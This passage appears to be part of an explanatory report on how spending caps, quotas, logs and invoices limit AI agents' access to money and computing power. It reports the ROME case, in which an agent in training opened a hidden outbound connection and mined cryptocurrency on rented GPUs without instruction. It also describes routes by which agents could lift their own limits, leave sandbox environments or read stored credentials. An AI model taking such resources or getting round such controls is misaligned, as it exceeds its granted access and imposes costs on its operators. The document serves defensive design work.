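The card-budget argument also bears on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their operators didn't intend. Safety researchers have long expected such systems to seek money and computing power, because these are useful for almost any goal. Researchers usually call these convergent instrumental goals, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the idea to a recent case.

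Keeping money away from an agent may not stop it from getting computing power, because it may use resources it can already access with its credentials or machines its operator has already given it.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes training an agent called ROME to write software and use tools. During the training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's servers, some of which looked like attempts to reach the internal network and some like cryptocurrency mining.

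The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared those times with its records of the agent's activity and found that the suspicious traffic occurred while the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started these actions itself.

In one instance the agent opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer. It also used graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts included no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it.

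The agent didn't need a card, a new account or a new server, because it used processors the team had already rented. A server costs the same per hour whether it trains a model or mines cryptocurrency, so the mining might not have triggered a spending cap. But it slowed the team's training, which made the training more expensive. Suppose a training job needs $30 of computing an hour for 24 hours, and the agent diverts a third of the capacity. The job now takes 36 hours and costs $1,080. The extra $360 is part of the training bill, and nothing on the invoice connects it to mining.

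The case is weaker evidence about the agent's goals. The team calls the behaviors "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. But it describes the incident in a section about collecting training data, so it isn't entirely clear which version of the model was responsible. The team doesn't say how much capacity was diverted or how much currency was mined, and it reports no sign that the agent had a plan for the proceeds. The agent may have been repeating patterns from its training data, with no wider aim.

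Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) notes that agents can use digital money to enter the economy, exchange funds and set up businesses. Whatever its motive, an agent that mined enough cryptocurrency could in principle pay for servers that neither its card limit nor its employer's cloud account covers.

Some computing power is available without payment. Cloudflare has introduced temporary accounts that let agents publish websites and run programs before anyone signs up, as Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque describe in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*. The accounts are meant for ordinary coding work, but they also mean that a company can't rely on withholding cards and cloud keys to stop an agent from running programs elsewhere.

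A test that only measures whether a model with a wallet rents servers would miss much of the problem. It would also need to measure whether the model starts servers that its task doesn't require, uses credentials meant for other work, or runs unrelated programs on machines it already controls.

### Who can raise the limit

A spending cap limits an agent only if permission to change it belongs to someone else. Even an agent that isn't misaligned might raise its own limit because the limit is blocking its task and raising it looks like a routine fix.

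On Stripe Projects, a developer can change a limit with one command, documented in Stripe's *projects billing*. Agents use the same commands as developers. When a limit stops an upgrade, Stripe advises customers to raise it with this command, and an agent that looked up the error could find and follow that advice. According to Lahtinen, a person has to set up the payment method on a Stripe web page, but Stripe describes no similar step for raising the limit.

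Kernel's guide for agents tells them to confirm that the limit covers a plan or ask the developer to raise it. This advice is sensible, but it works only if the agent follows it.

Banna, the product's lead, reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents make 70% of the requests for API resources through Stripe's command-line tool. If anyone can change a spending limit from this tool, then so can agents, its main users. Banna also argues that agents can't affect live services, because they start in a separate development environment with its own credentials. But Stripe's documentation includes a command for switching environments, so an agent with permission to use it could leave that environment.

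Anthropic more clearly separates the right to spend credit from the right to buy it. It says that only someone with an Admin or Billing role can buy more credit or change the payment card in its console. An agent that has only an API key can use up a $100 balance but can't refill it. However, an agent that controls a browser in which an administrator is logged in can also buy credit and change the card.

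Many coding agents run on a developer's computer under the developer's logins. Vercel, for example, lets customers remove a team's gateway budget from the command line, so an agent using an administrator's login might be able to remove it too. To prevent this, the developer's company can give each agent its own login that can use services but not change budgets, and leave the card issuer's settings and the provider's caps to people whose accounts the agent can't access.

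The agent also shouldn't be able to get around the cap by creating a key, a project or a billing account without a limit, or by finding another credential. Stripe Projects saves a project's credentials in an unencrypted file on the developer's computer so that the app can use them, and doesn't erase old entries when the developer removes a service. An agent on that computer may be able to read keys for services it was never meant to use.

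### Quotas, ceilings, records and the invoice

An agent whose card budget doesn't cover its cloud use still faces other limits, such as quotas, which can slow that use. If a server quota held the agent in the example to $5 an hour instead of $30, it would use $120 worth of servers in a day.

Model providers' own spending ceilings can stop an agent even if the customer has set no limit. An agent spending $30 an hour would reach the $250 monthly ceiling on Gemini's lowest paid tier after about 8 hours and 20 minutes, and the $500 ceiling on Anthropic's Start tier after 16 hours and 40 minutes.

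Usage records show some things that a bill doesn't. In the ROME case, an activity log may have had no launch to record, but the firewall detected the traffic. Records of processor use can also show that a machine is still busy after its official job has finished.

The invoice comes last, but it covers everything the provider charges for, including services nobody thought to monitor. It is most useful for catching slow spending. A $1-an-hour server that an agent secretly ran would cost $720 over 30 days, and the company could find it on the first invoice and delete it. The charge would be easy to overlook on a $100,000 bill, but it would stand out if each agent had its own account and somebody expected that agent's account to cost $50.

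The table compares these controls for three ways in which an agent could get computing power.

| Control | Buying from a new provider with its card | Launching servers with the company's key | Diverting servers that are already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card limit | Works if the provider charges first | No effect | No effect |
| Provider's hard cap | Only if the new account has one | Works after a delay, if it covers servers | Little effect, because the hourly cost stays the same |
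| Quota on servers | Only the new provider's quota applies | Limits the number of servers immediately | No effect |
| Company's activity log | Doesn't cover the new provider | Shows the launch within minutes | May show nothing unusual |
| Network and processor monitoring | Doesn't cover the new provider's servers | Can show unusual activity | Can show unusual activity, as it did with ROME |
| Bill | Card statement shows the purchase | Invoice shows the servers, perhaps weeks later | Invoice shows only the normal servers |

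A card limit restricts only purchases from new providers, but those purchases may be the hardest for the company to undo. If an agent launches servers in the company's own account, the company owes the money but can see the servers and shut them down. If the agent rents servers in an account the company doesn't know about, blocking the card won't necessarily stop the servers, and the company may have no login to delete them.
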